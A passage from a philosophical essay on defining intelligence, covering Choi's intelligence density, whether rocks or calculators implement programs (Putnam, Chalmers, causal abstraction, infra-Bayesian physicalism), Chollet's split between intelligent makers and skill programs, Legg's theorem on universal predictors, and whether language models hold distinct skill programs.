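The same difficulty appears in a much simpler case, which Choi does not discuss. Suppose a 50-bit program receives two $n$-digit numbers and prints them out again. It has as many outputs as there are pairs of numbers, and the outputs are as independent of one another as the pairs. Its density is therefore 16 times that of the multiplication algorithm at every length and grows without bound, so the definition counts the copying program as knowing.

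The copying program's answer to 23 × 14, "23, 14", is wrong, but that doesn't exclude the program, because correctness plays no part in Choi's formula. He writes that a system whose density grows while its outputs are wrong is "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". He brings in correctness later to deal with a source of truly random digits, which also passes the test. Even then, correctness can't exclude the copying program, because Choi defines it relative to a domain, and copying is a domain too. A scribe who reproduces a contract exactly has done the job right. Choi also measures contextuality, which is high when the context makes an output easy to predict, and a copy of something in the context is about as predictable as an output can be.

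Choi excludes programs that generate pseudo-random numbers because each output determines the next. But those are successive outputs from a single starting number. If we start the program from different numbers, just as we give the multiplication algorithm different factors, the results can be as independent as the products are.

The best reply is probably to accept the result. The copying program knows copying and the algorithm knows multiplication, but neither knows much. Choi is already committed to something like this. He says that multiplication is more complex than addition but "not more intelligent", because both procedures generalize equally well, and copying generalizes just as well. But he then has no way to rank a person above a copying program, since both know something and the program has by far the higher density. A defender could count how many different domains a system knows,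 but would need a rule for telling one domain from another.

One could instead require a program to do some work on its input. Kolmogorov complexity can't measure that work, because a short program can multiply two numbers just as a short program can copy them. The difference is in the number of steps. Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ products of single digits, while copying them takes about $2n$ steps. But if we counted a program's steps, adding pointless ones to a copying program would make it count as more intelligent. To prevent that, we would have to count the fewest steps in which any program could do the task, and for most tasks nobody knows that number.

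### A pocket calculator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, writes that "calculators outperform us in arithmetic", and lists them with bats and chess programs as superhuman in a narrow domain. Few people would call a calculator intelligent. On Choi's definition, whether it is depends on how it computes. One calculator might multiply with a circuit built for exactly eight digits, and so compute without knowing. Another might apply a few fixed rules digit by digit, so that only its display and memory limit it to eight. Both would give the same answer to any problem that fits on the display.

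We draw much the same distinction when we judge people. Levesque notes that, strictly speaking, the person with the pamphlet has learned only to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We still say, as a "courtesy", that this person can add, because one more page of instructions would cover lists of any length. We wouldn't say so of someone who had only memorized the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. We can extend the same courtesy to the second calculator but not to the first. Brock would probably exclude both, since they use one kind of computation and their parts interact only in the ways their designers planned.

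Choi compares intelligence density to temperature, which every object has. A block of ice has a temperature, but nobody calls it warm. Similarly, we could say that a calculator has a little intelligence but reserve the word "intelligent" for things that have a lot. Someone who finds it absurd to call any calculator intelligent may therefore be objecting only to the adjective.

That answers the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't explain why we should call what the calculator does a small amount of "intelligence" and not just "computation". The best reason would be that a mind consists only of such pieces. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, comes close to saying this in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. He thinks there is no master algorithm, only "a tremendous number of special cases" that we learn and encode in our brains. This would explain why nobody has found an "IQ gland", a spot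 in the brain where an injury removes only the ability to solve new problems. Patel objected that his smart friends seem to have more general mental power, not a longer list of tricks. Branwen answered that they have more computing power to find the tricks.

### A program that cannot learn

Branwen doesn't fully hold the program view. In his answer to Patel, he describes intelligence as "search over Turing machines", where a Turing machine is an idealized computer that runs a single program. On that description, the special-case programs are what the search finds, much as Chollet would say. Someone who fully holds the program view has to maintain that the programs are still intelligent after the search has stopped.

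Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, replies to Chollet by name and argues that a system that can't learn can still be intelligent. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a chosen set of judges can't tell from the originals, within some tolerance. Suppose developers freeze a language model's weights and remove all randomness from its answers. If it still answers the questions in some field correctly, Ng calls it intelligent in that field, although it will never improve. On this view, Chollet's efficiency is a separate property that concerns how a system moves from one set of abilities to the next, and a system can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Ng doesn't equate intelligence with programs either, since the definition depends only on a system's outputs and Ng expressly allows systems that rely on memorization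 to qualify.

A student in Gurevich's dialogue raises a smaller objection to Chollet's description of intelligence as a process. The student had always thought of it as a capacity. A system can have a capacity while learning nothing, so on this view a fixed program could be intelligent.

The strongest case for the fixed program may be a mathematician who, after an illness, can't form lasting memories. She can still prove theorems and see through a bad argument, and it would be cruel as well as wrong to say that she had lost her intelligence. Chollet could reply that, unlike the long-multiplication algorithm, she still learns within an afternoon. If we show her an unfamiliar puzzle, she works out its rules and applies them, though she forgets them by morning.

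This reply is right about long multiplication, but it doesn't apply to every program with fixed instructions. A program could work out a rule from a few examples, apply it and then erase its notes, all without changing its instructions. The mathematician's case supports calling that program intelligent, but it gives much weaker support for calling a program intelligent if it can answer only one kind of question.

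Choi avoids the issue by limiting his definition to what a finished program can do, whether a teacher, a programmer or a training procedure produced it. He calls building and changing such programs "understanding" and leaves it to future work. In Choi's terms, Chollet's engineer, who studies a type of test question and writes code to solve it, would have understanding, and the code would have intelligence. Chollet says the engineer has intelligence and the code has skill. Choi and Chollet can agree on everything the engineer and the code can do, and differ only over which ability to call intelligence.

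## When a physical system counts as computing a program

The program view can rate a calculator that works digit by digit above one with a fixed eight-digit circuit only if there is a fact about which program each runs. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such facts are worthless, because any object runs almost any program under a suitable interpretation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that applies even to a rock. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, every rock runs long multiplication, and the program view cannot rank any system above another.

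### A rock as a traffic light

Putnam's proof is about finite-state automata, machines with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. A British traffic light is an automaton with four states: red, red and amber together, green, and amber. After amber, it returns to red. Putnam counts an object as running an automaton if we can match the object's physical states to the automaton's states so that both go through the same sequence.

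Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly affect it, so Putnam assumes that it is never in the same total state twice. Let $s_1$ stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ for those in the second, and so on up to $s_4$. We can then match $s_1$ to $s_4$ to the successive states of the traffic light, or equally well to those of a countdown.

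| Minute from | Rock | As a traffic light | As a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $s_1$ | red | 3 |
| 12:01 | $s_2$ | red and amber | 2 |
| 12:02 | $s_3$ | green | 1 |
| 12:03 | $s_4$ | amber | 0 |

If we keep watching until 12:08, "red" will mean "$s_1$ or $s_5$", "red and amber" will mean "$s_2$ or $s_6$", and so on. The trick works for any automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a state. Choi acknowledges that it would also give everything an infinite intelligence density, but replies that relabelling states afterwards creates no independent outputs.

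Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on the objection that "$s_1$ or $s_5$" is not a real physical state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He thinks the argument makes a different mistake.

### What the rock would have done

Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. A traffic light changes from green to amber whatever the weather, but if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't include. An automaton's rule also covers changes that don't occur on a particular run. Suppose the light has a button that makes it change from green to amber early, and nobody presses it all morning. The button is still part of how the light works, but nothing in the rock corresponds to it.

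Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to hold for every state and every input in the automaton's rule. If the object were in the matching physical state and received the matching input, it would have to move to the right next state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) applies this to multiplication. To count as multiplying, an object would have to reliably give the right answer for every input, not just match one run of 3 × 3 = 9.

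This excludes an ordinary rock, but Chalmers shows that a rock with a clock and a dial would pass if the automaton had no inputs. The clock can be any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and the dial can be any part that stays where we set it. The dial's other settings supply physical states for the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reaches. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they only run through a fixed sequence of states.

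In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on one particular run. This is a serious challenge to the view that running a program makes a system conscious, since it is hard to see how an input the system never receives could affect what it feels now. The claim matters much less for intelligence. Being able to multiply means being able to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, so we need facts about what the system would do.

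### Two ways to multiply 12 by 13

Those facts still don't settle which program a system runs. Suppose one clerk works out 12 × 13 by long multiplication, adding 12 × 3 = 36 and 12 × 10 = 120 to get 156. Another clerk repeatedly halves the first number, ignoring remainders, and doubles the second, which gives the pairs 12 and 13, 6 and 26, 3 and 52, and 1 and 104. This clerk then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with an odd number, 52 and 104, and also gets 156. The two clerks compute the same function, since they give the same output for every input, but they use different algorithms. A multiplication table also gives the same outputs for the inputs it lists. The program view needs facts about algorithms, because facts about functions would not distinguish the table from either clerk.

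Putnam argued that an object that gives the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrates the problem with one machine that answers 0 to every number and another that tests whether the number is prime, then answers 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of every input, it meets Chalmers's conditions for running the second machine's program, though we would not normally say it is testing for primes. The list determines which state the prime tester would be in by now, so we can match each possible list to that state. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for this kind of automaton. He adds that Block's table of conversations may qualify in the same way, because each remark leads to a new branch of the tree.

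He solves this by describing programs with automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object and change correctly when the other parts differ. Long multiplication has such parts. If we change the first clerk's 36 to 46 halfway through, the answer becomes 166. The second clerk never writes 36, but changing that clerk's 52 to 62 also makes the answer 166. The list of inputs fails this test because the mapping gives the wrong next state when we combine part of one state with part of another.

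A false implementation can still pass if every part keeps a complete record of all the other parts. With three parts, the object must triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large as at the start. No physical object is likely to do this. Chalmers still wants to exclude such objects in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. His condition may also be too strict, because an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves data around, so its parts don't stay in separate regions.

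### Limits on the mapping

Changing the clerk's 36 to see what happens is an example of an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a definition of running a program out of such interventions. In symbols, a physical system $\mathcal{L}$ runs a program $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

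for every intervention $i$ in a suitable set. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the system after the intervention, $\omega$ translates the intervention into a change to the program, and $\tau$ translates the system's states into the program's states. It must make no difference whether we interfere with the system and translate the result, or translate the interference first and then run the program.

One example is a program that checks whether its first two inputs are equal, whether its last two are equal, and then whether those two results agree. A small neural network with thirteen units can run it. Two of the units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to the program's first result. If we give these two units the values they would have for another set of inputs, the network's final answer changes just as the program's would if we replaced its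 first result in the same way.

Whether a system counts as computing a program then depends on which translations we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. So the problem of Putnam's rock returns, even though the definition covers interventions. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which are roughly weighted sums of the units' values, on the hypothesis that networks store information that way. Without this limit, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the translation's simplicity against its accuracy. Chalmers hoped to avoid having to separate natural states from unnatural ones, but deciding which translations are too complicated raises the same question.

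Even simple translations can give different answers about what a system computes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the example of a logic gate that produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 0 only if both inputs are 0. Both descriptions hold for every input, so no fact about what the gate would do favors one over the other. This is only a limited problem for the program view, because the two descriptions have the same structure and could receive the same score on a sensible measure.

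Chalmers accepts that one object can run several programs at once and that our purposes affect which one we mention. But he insists that whether an object runs a given program is objective. He applies this to Searle's Chinese room, where he finds two programs, one in the man's brain and one in the changing marks on the paper. If minds come from running programs, he thinks we should expect two minds there and attribute each to a combination of an object and a program.

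### Software without a machine

Bennett believes that most theories of AI contain a mistake similar to one in Descartes's theory of mind. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Theorists of AI imagine software that controls a machine through an interpreter, which turns the software's instructions into actions. Bennett calls this computational dualism. In his notation, $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world in which the system pursues its goals. The result, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, depends on the interpreter as well as the software, so we cannot say how well the software performs on its own.

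For example, suppose the last line of the long-multiplication page reads "give the sum", and a clerk takes "sum" to mean the difference. For 23 × 14, the clerk correctly finds 92 and 230 but then answers 138. The page hasn't changed, so the ability to multiply can't be in the page alone.

Bennett also applies the objection to success measures, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. If a system only predicts a sequence, changing the reference machine alters its number of errors by at most a constant. But AIXI also acts, and Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can ruin its performance. Bennett takes this result as a sign that the whole idea of intelligent software is flawed.

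But the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure determines how much weight each possible environment gets. It does not carry out the agent's instructions, as hardware does. Their agent is defined as a rule from histories to actions, so the rule includes any effect the hardware has on the agent's choices. Their measure does depend on an arbitrary choice, as Bennett says, but this is because someone has to choose the reference machine, not because the measure rates uninterpreted software.

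Chalmers's account suggests that the program view could reply by attributing intelligence to a program only when something runs it. What a running machine does is a fact about its causal organization. The clerk who misreads "sum" is running a different program from the clerk who reads it correctly. Machines with different hardware can run the same program if their parts affect one another in the same pattern. This answers the charge of dualism, but measures based on the length of the software still have a problem, because the length depends on what the machine running it can already do. A clerk who knows how to multiply needs only the word "multiply", while one who doesn't needs a page of instructions.

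Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the environment and treats every fact as the set of states in which it is true. An abstraction layer, in his terms, is a finite selection of these facts, such as all the facts about one computer. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, all described within the layer, and a policy is a statement that restricts which outputs the system may give. Many policies usually fit the examples seen so far. Bennett recommends the weakest, the one compatible with the most further statements, because "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". He proves that if all tasks in the layer are equally probable, the weakest policy is the most likely to generalize. For Bennett, intelligence is the ability to generalize from few examples, and the weakest policies set its upper limit.

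Weakness has an advantage over Occam's razor because it depends on what a policy permits, whereas simplicity depends on how the policy is written down. But the choice of layer now has much the same influence that the reference machine had, because selecting different facts produces different tasks and can change which policy is weakest. Bennett could answer that the physical machine determines the layer, and he does give a way to compare layers for the same task. His assumption that all tasks are equally probable is harder to defend. He argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment favors some goals over others, but equal probabilities also depend on how we count tasks.

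Bennett's proposal can't be used to determine which algorithm a system uses, because he describes minds entirely by their inputs and outputs. The two clerks who multiply 12 by 13 by different methods therefore have the same policy.

### Which programs the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define which programs the universe runs without starting from a boundary between an agent and its environment. AIXI's hypotheses describe only what reaches its own senses, so if someone covers its camera, AIXI has to give weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the picture goes black. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead give the agent hypotheses about the whole universe. The agent then has to locate itself by working out where in the universe its own program is running.

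The central idea, as Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is that the universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9. Suppose we don't know whether the answer is 63 or 42. A working calculator would display 63 in one case and 42 in the other, so a universe that contains the calculator runs this multiplication. A rock would presumably look the same in both cases, so it gives us no reason to say that the universe runs the multiplication.

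The difference can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and an unreliable lamp lights up 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if it is 0. The probability that the universe is not running the program is then at most

$$1 - d(\phi_0, \phi_1) = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the probabilities of what we would see for each output, and $d$ is the distance between them, here just the difference between 90% and 20%. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the distance would be 0 and the limit would be 1, so the program might not be running at all.

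"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the theory handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each possibility. Kosoy's agents can use a set of probability distributions, without judging which is more likely, and prepare for the worst case. The definition requires this kind of ignorance about what programs output. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the definition would imply that more or less all programs are always running.

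Infra-Bayesian physicalism would let the program view determine whether a system computes a program by asking what depends on the program's output, instead of relying on a mapping that an observer chooses. The original version can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might reveal small traces of the computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a stricter version that starts from the possibilities in which the fewest computations run.

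Neither version distinguishes a table from an algorithm. The printed table would also have looked different if 7 × 9 had been 42, and even 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid count as an instance of the computation. The two ways of multiplying 12 by 13 also have the same output, so an agent that knows this will treat any evidence of one output as evidence of the other. A defender could treat the steps as separate programs and ask whether anything depends on 12 × 3 = 36, which the first clerk writes down and the second doesn't, but someone would still have to decide which steps to include.

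Kosoy and Appel also use their framework to define a measure of intelligence, which belongs to the success view. An agent scores higher the less likely a randomly chosen policy is to do at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. The score depends on the agent's goals, the starting beliefs and how we choose the random policies. Kosoy and Appel suggest favouring simplicity for the last two, which would presumably again require choosing a reference machine.

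Kosoy and Appel are less sure whether there is an objective fact about which programs the universe runs. If a hypothesis already includes the answer to a calculation, the theory counts that calculation as running, whatever the physical world is like. Kosoy's example is that the universe is always running 2 + 2. Someone who knows that 7 × 9 is 63 therefore has to pretend not to know it in order to use the theory to distinguish a calculator from a rock. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical universe, so another agent who knows about it should agree that the calculation is running. They think this may make the matter objective, but have not yet worked out a formal theory of such agreement.

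## Whether the maker of programs can be separated from the programs

Even if we know which programs a system runs, we still have to decide whether the intelligence belongs to those programs or to whatever made them. Chollet says it belongs to the maker. That sounds right for an engineer's code, but it is harder to apply to the engineer, because something else made the engineer too.

### From evolution to a page of code

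Suppose an engineer writes a program that sorts invoices. The engineer took years to learn programming, using a brain that grew under the influence of genes that natural selection had shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet describes evolution as a very slow channel that passes information from the environment into DNA, but only if it matters for survival and stays true for a long time. He thinks people get their basic assumptions about objects and numbers this way. They also start life with strategies for learning, and he says these strategies *are* intelligence, so a test should correct for built-in knowledge but not for them.

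On this account, evolution made the engineer, whom Chollet considers intelligent. If a product has only skill and its maker has the intelligence, then the engineer has only skill and evolution has the intelligence. Chollet observes that evolution fits widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call it intelligent because it isn't enough like a human. But neither he nor anyone else concludes that engineers are unintelligent.

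The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* makes fun of a similar inference, that whatever builds a system must be at least as smart as the system: "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A strand of RNA that copies itself in a tidal pool may be the ancestor of an entire ecology, but the ecology can do far more in a given time. By the same reasoning, we can't call a product unintelligent merely because something made it. If the invoice program is unintelligent, it must be because of something it can't do, and the obvious candidate is learning.

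### One program in both roles

A product can learn, however, and Chollet's definitions allow for this. A skill program consists of a fixed rule and a working memory. It takes a situation $s$ and the current memory $m$, and returns a response $r$ and a new memory $m'$:

$$f(s, m) = (r, m')$$

If we hold the memory constant, $f$ is a rule for turning situations into responses. Whenever $f$ changes its memory, it in effect replaces one such rule with another. For example, $f$ might be a program that follows written instructions, multiplying if its memory contains a page on long multiplication and dividing if it contains a page on long division. If $f$ can also write such pages after seeing a few worked examples, it makes programs, although its own instructions never change.

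Chollet's intelligent system has much the same structure. One fixed rule generates skill programs, another updates the system's state, and only the state changes. The main formal difference is that the intelligent system receives feedback on its responses and a skill program doesn't. But the situation it receives can contain the same information, as when a video game displays the score.

Chollet says that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence if the task is a "meta-task involving skill-acquisition across a broad range of tasks". Suppose developers train a network on thousands of small puzzles, each with its own rule and three examples, and then freeze its weights. Relative to the training procedure, the network is a skill program for solving unfamiliar puzzles. It is also an intelligent system, because it works out the rule of each new puzzle from three examples. In-context learning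 seems to put language models in the same position.

A skill can also become part of the maker. A pupil learns to read one year and learns long multiplication from a textbook the next. Reading was a product of the pupil's intelligence, and the pupil now uses it to learn other skills. Chollet sets such cases aside by assuming, for simplicity, that a system begins each new task with only its built-in knowledge. He says the definitions could cover lifelong learning too. In that case, the skill programs a system has already written are part of the intelligent system when it begins a new task.

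Chollet's separation of intelligent systems from skill programs works well as a conceptual device, but it doesn't show that they are different kinds of thing.

### How small a general learner can be

A theorem about prediction limits the case for treating the maker as special because it is small and general, while the programs it makes are numerous and specific. If a tiny engine could learn anything, it would be natural to locate the intelligence in the engine and treat everything it learned as content. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proved the theorem a year before the definition of universal intelligence was published.

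In this theorem, a predictor is a program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It may use unlimited time and memory. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate.

Consider a simple predictor that guesses 0 at the start and after that always guesses that the last bit will repeat. We can build a sequence that defeats it by writing down the opposite of each guess. The first guess is 0, so we write 1. The second guess is 1, so we write 0. The result is 101010…, which most children could continue but this predictor gets wrong every time. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same recipe produces another sequence that defeats the better one. For any predictor $p$, the recipe is

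$$x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k)$$

A program that generates this sequence, $\omega$, needs only a copy of $p$ and a few lines that run it and reverse its answers. So $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, where $c$ is the length of those few lines. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most $n$. It can't learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. It follows that

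$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ must therefore have a complexity of about $n$. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because at each step we can write down the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

The argument descends from one Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains how it applies to the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which weights hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, but only because no program can compute its predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can run has restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and not others. Any real maker of programs therefore already has some content of its own.

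Legg also showed that a predictor with slightly more than $n$ bits is enough. We give it the number $h$ of programs up to $n$ bits long that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs up to that length side by side until $h$ of them have each produced one more bit than the predictor has seen. It then uses the first one whose output matches what it has seen to predict the next bit. At first it may choose the wrong program, but eventually only the $h$ endless programs produce enough bits, and it stops making mistakes.

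The instructions for doing this are short, and nearly all the predictor's complexity comes from $h$. Without $h$, the predictor couldn't distinguish a slow program from one that will never produce output. Even a predictor that satisfies the theorem can therefore consist of a short program and one very long number.

The theorem rules out a small program that learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity, but a small program can learn some very complex ones. For example, a string of a million random bits repeated forever has a complexity of about a million, yet a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Complexity doesn't guarantee ability either, since, as *Complexity and Intelligence* points out, you would become more complex by swallowing a bucket of random bits.

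The theorem also allows a tiny engine that learns any sequence a computer could produce in a practical amount of time. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program up to $n$ bits long for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit with the first program that fits. This predictor is extremely general but useless in practice, because after only 100 bits its next guess could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. We can't use a tiny general engine mostly because we lack the time to run it.

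Legg also showed that, for large $n$, designers cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. The program would need only enough extra bits to write down $n$, but the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about $n$, which is a contradiction when $n$ is large. For reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

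### What a short learning algorithm turns into

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but expects it to look like noise after it has learned and modified itself for long enough. Wyeth calls the argument speculative and uses it to question whether elegant AI would be safer. The argument also bears on whether the intelligence is in the algorithm or in what it produces. Wyeth notes that the algorithm that trains a language model is fairly simple, but that we don't really care how the model performs during training. People use the large, complicated trained model, which learns from examples in a prompt after the training algorithm has finished running, so the training algorithm's output is itself a learner.

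Wyeth cites Legg's theorem in support, but it doesn't help much here because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, unlike ordinary text. A commenter on Wyeth's post gives a simpler reason, which is that the world is complicated. An AI system needs many facts, such as that tires are usually black. Programmers could write millions of these facts into the source code, making it enormous, or write a learning algorithm that discovers them. The second option keeps the source code short, but the facts still end up in the trained program.

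The claim about noise is less convincing. Wyeth thinks of understanding as compression, and a string that nobody can compress any further has no visible pattern. Wyeth therefore pictures deep knowledge as "executable noise", which looks random from outside but works on the right machine. But trained networks can be far from fully compressed, as Do and colleagues found when they removed most of the weights from a network that drew a picture.

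A program that learns without outside data can't produce true noise at all. If a program $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

because anyone who has $f$ and $x$ can produce $f(x)$ again. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss what this implies for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure are short, while the trained network takes up megabytes. But since the short program can regenerate the network, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the program's. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

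Finzi and colleagues think this clearly misses the point because it assumes that the observer has unlimited computing power. An observer who can't repeat thousands of hours of training can learn a great deal from the network that they can't learn from the short program. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

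In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly mastered rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more training, and absorbed much more structure than on the other two. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run. The experiment shows that a short program can produce rich structure as well as apparent noise, though it tested simple data-generating programs rather than learning algorithms.

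The same work helps explain why the trained program is so large. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules make patterns spread across a grid, and an observer with enough computing power can predict them by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer with less power has to recognize recurring objects, such as the moving patterns called "gliders", and learn what happens when they collide. This method takes a longer program but far fewer steps. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life satisfies their formal definition of this trade-off, but they report evidence of it from a network trained on rule 54.

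People also store answers to save time when they memorize the multiplication table. The large program that training produces is more than a record of the maker's work, because it can do in seconds what would take the maker far longer to do from scratch.

Another commenter on Wyeth's post argues that what a system learns need not be opaque. In some programming languages, programs can be added together somewhat like numbers, so a learner could build large programs out of parts and preserve much of their structure. The commenter concedes that even a system with a transparent structure may behave unpredictably. Wyeth also appeals to Blum's speedup theorem, which implies that some problems have no fastest program. A third commenter answers that these gains come from replacing long computations with stored answers that no program could find in general. This commenter says there is a fastest program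 among those we can prove correct from the standard axioms of mathematics.

### What changes with experience

Defenders of the learning view can accept that the same thing may be both a maker and a product, but still distinguish the two roles by what changes with experience. A pupil who had seen divisions instead of multiplications would have learned to divide, while the page of instructions for long multiplication would be the same whatever problems the clerk had met. Pupils also differ in how many examples they need to reach the same skill, and this difference is real whatever we call it. I think this is the learning view's best reply.

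What changes, however, depends on how long we watch.

| Time span | What stays the same | What changes with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of years | Inheritance, mutation and selection | Genes |
| A lifetime | Genes | The brain and its skills |
| An afternoon | Most of the engineer's skills | The engineer's memory and the code |
| One run of the code | The code | The contents of its memory |

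Genes, skills and code all appear in both columns. Each is made over a longer time span and helps to make something else over a shorter one.

Whether the maker can be separated from the programs also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A calculator never learns, but a system that includes the company that makes it learns whenever a customer complains and an engineer fixes the fault. Chollet mentions companies, markets and science as systems that fit common definitions of intelligence, though we don't usually call them intelligent.

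These choices can change a system's score on Chollet's measure, which divides generalization difficulty by priors plus experience. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. A child is born with 40 of those bits and gets another 50 from lessons, absorbing each one immediately. The child's priors are 0.4 and experience is 0.5, for a total of 0.9.

Now suppose we start the clock before the child's ancestors had evolved any of this knowledge. The priors fall to 0, and the 40 bits count as experience. If evolution had absorbed them immediately, the total would still be 0.9, because for a learner that absorbs everything,

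$$P + E = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid I_{\text{end}})}{K(S)}$$

where $S$ is the shortest solution and $I_{\text{end}}$ is the system at the end of training. The starting point drops out. But evolution learns slowly, and Chollet's measure counts useful information again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it. If evolution needed to meet each of the 40 bits ten times, they would count as 4.0, and the total would be 4.5. If the generalization difficulty stayed the same, the score would fall to a fifth of what it was, although the child hadn't changed.

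Both scores could be correct, because one is for the child and the other is for the child's whole line of descent. A teacher would want the child's score. For a neural network, we similarly have to decide whether to start measuring before or after training. If we start before training, the training data count as experience, and if we start after, whatever the network retained from the data counts as priors.

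Once people agree on a boundary and a time span, they should be able to agree on what the system can do and how quickly it improves. They may still disagree about the word "intelligence", as Chollet and Choi do. But it is a mistake to call programs *only* outputs, because some of them go on to learn. We don't yet know how much of a particular brain's or network's learning depends on mechanisms it started with and how much on programs it acquired later. Two pupils may learn history equally fast, one because of a naturally good memory and the other because of a method of taking notes, and we can't use a definition of intelligence to find out which pupil is which.

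## The claim that a language model is a store of skilled programs

Calling a large language model a collection of skilled programs that people can read implies that it contains many distinct programs, that these programs are good at their tasks, and that people can read them. Any one of these claims could be false while the other two are true. A model might use a single complicated computation to answer every kind of request. It might contain thousands of separate programs that work only on inputs resembling its training text. Or its programs might be separate and excellent, but encoded in weights that nobody can understand.

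The first claim is easy to make true by definition. A network computes one function $F$ from prompts to outputs. If we fix one part of the prompt, $k$, and vary the rest, $x$, we get

$$F_k(x) = F(k, x)$$

When the prompt $k$ is "translate into French", $F_k$ is a translation program, and when it is "summarize", $F_k$ is a summarizing program. But we could also describe a page of instructions for long multiplication as one program that multiplies by 7, another that multiplies by 8, and so on for every number, although the page contains a single method. Counting programs is meaningful only if separate parts of the network do separate jobs, so that damage to one leaves the others working. We can't tell from prompts alone whether the network is divided this way.

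### From word vectors to vector programs

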